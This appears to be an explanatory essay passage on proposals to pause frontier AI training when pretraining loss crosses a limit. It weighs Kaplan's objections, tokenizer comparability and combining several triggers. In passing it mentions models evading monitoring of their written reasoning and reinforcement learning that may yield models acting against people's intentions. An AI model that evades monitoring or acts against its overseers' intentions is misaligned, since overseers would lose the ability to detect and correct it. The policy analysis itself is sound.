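Any such limit would have to work quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Models would have taken about 11 months to pass through Pachocki's window at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to develop better monitoring. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, since OpenAI acknowledges that it measured perplexity on a small amount of text.

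Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems through rewards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

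Kaplan also argues that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. He adds that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) includes a further point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the pause to find better training methods and then move faster once it ended.

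Scores from different companies are not directly comparable either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, and only the second appears to have crossed the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. But the companies would also need to use the same text, and OpenAI took its text from its own private code. If it shared that code, rivals might train their models on it.

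Kaplan's first objection is enough to rule out perplexity as the only trigger. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from OpenAI's own data, in which pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But Pachocki did not propose using perplexity alone. Kaplan would keep loss and add three measures: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. His evidence also relies on an index that Anthropic controls, so outsiders would need to check that index as carefully as OpenAI's measure.

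The two companies could combine their measures by pausing whenever any measure crosses its limit. If three independent measures each had a 60% chance of detecting a dangerous model and a 5% chance of a false alarm, together they would catch about 94% of dangerous models and wrongly stop about 14% of safe ones. As with any threshold, whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a pause would do. The companies would also have to agree on when a pause ends. Pachocki suggests waiting for a successor to the tools that monitor models' written reasoning, and someone would need to test that successor before anyone relied on it.
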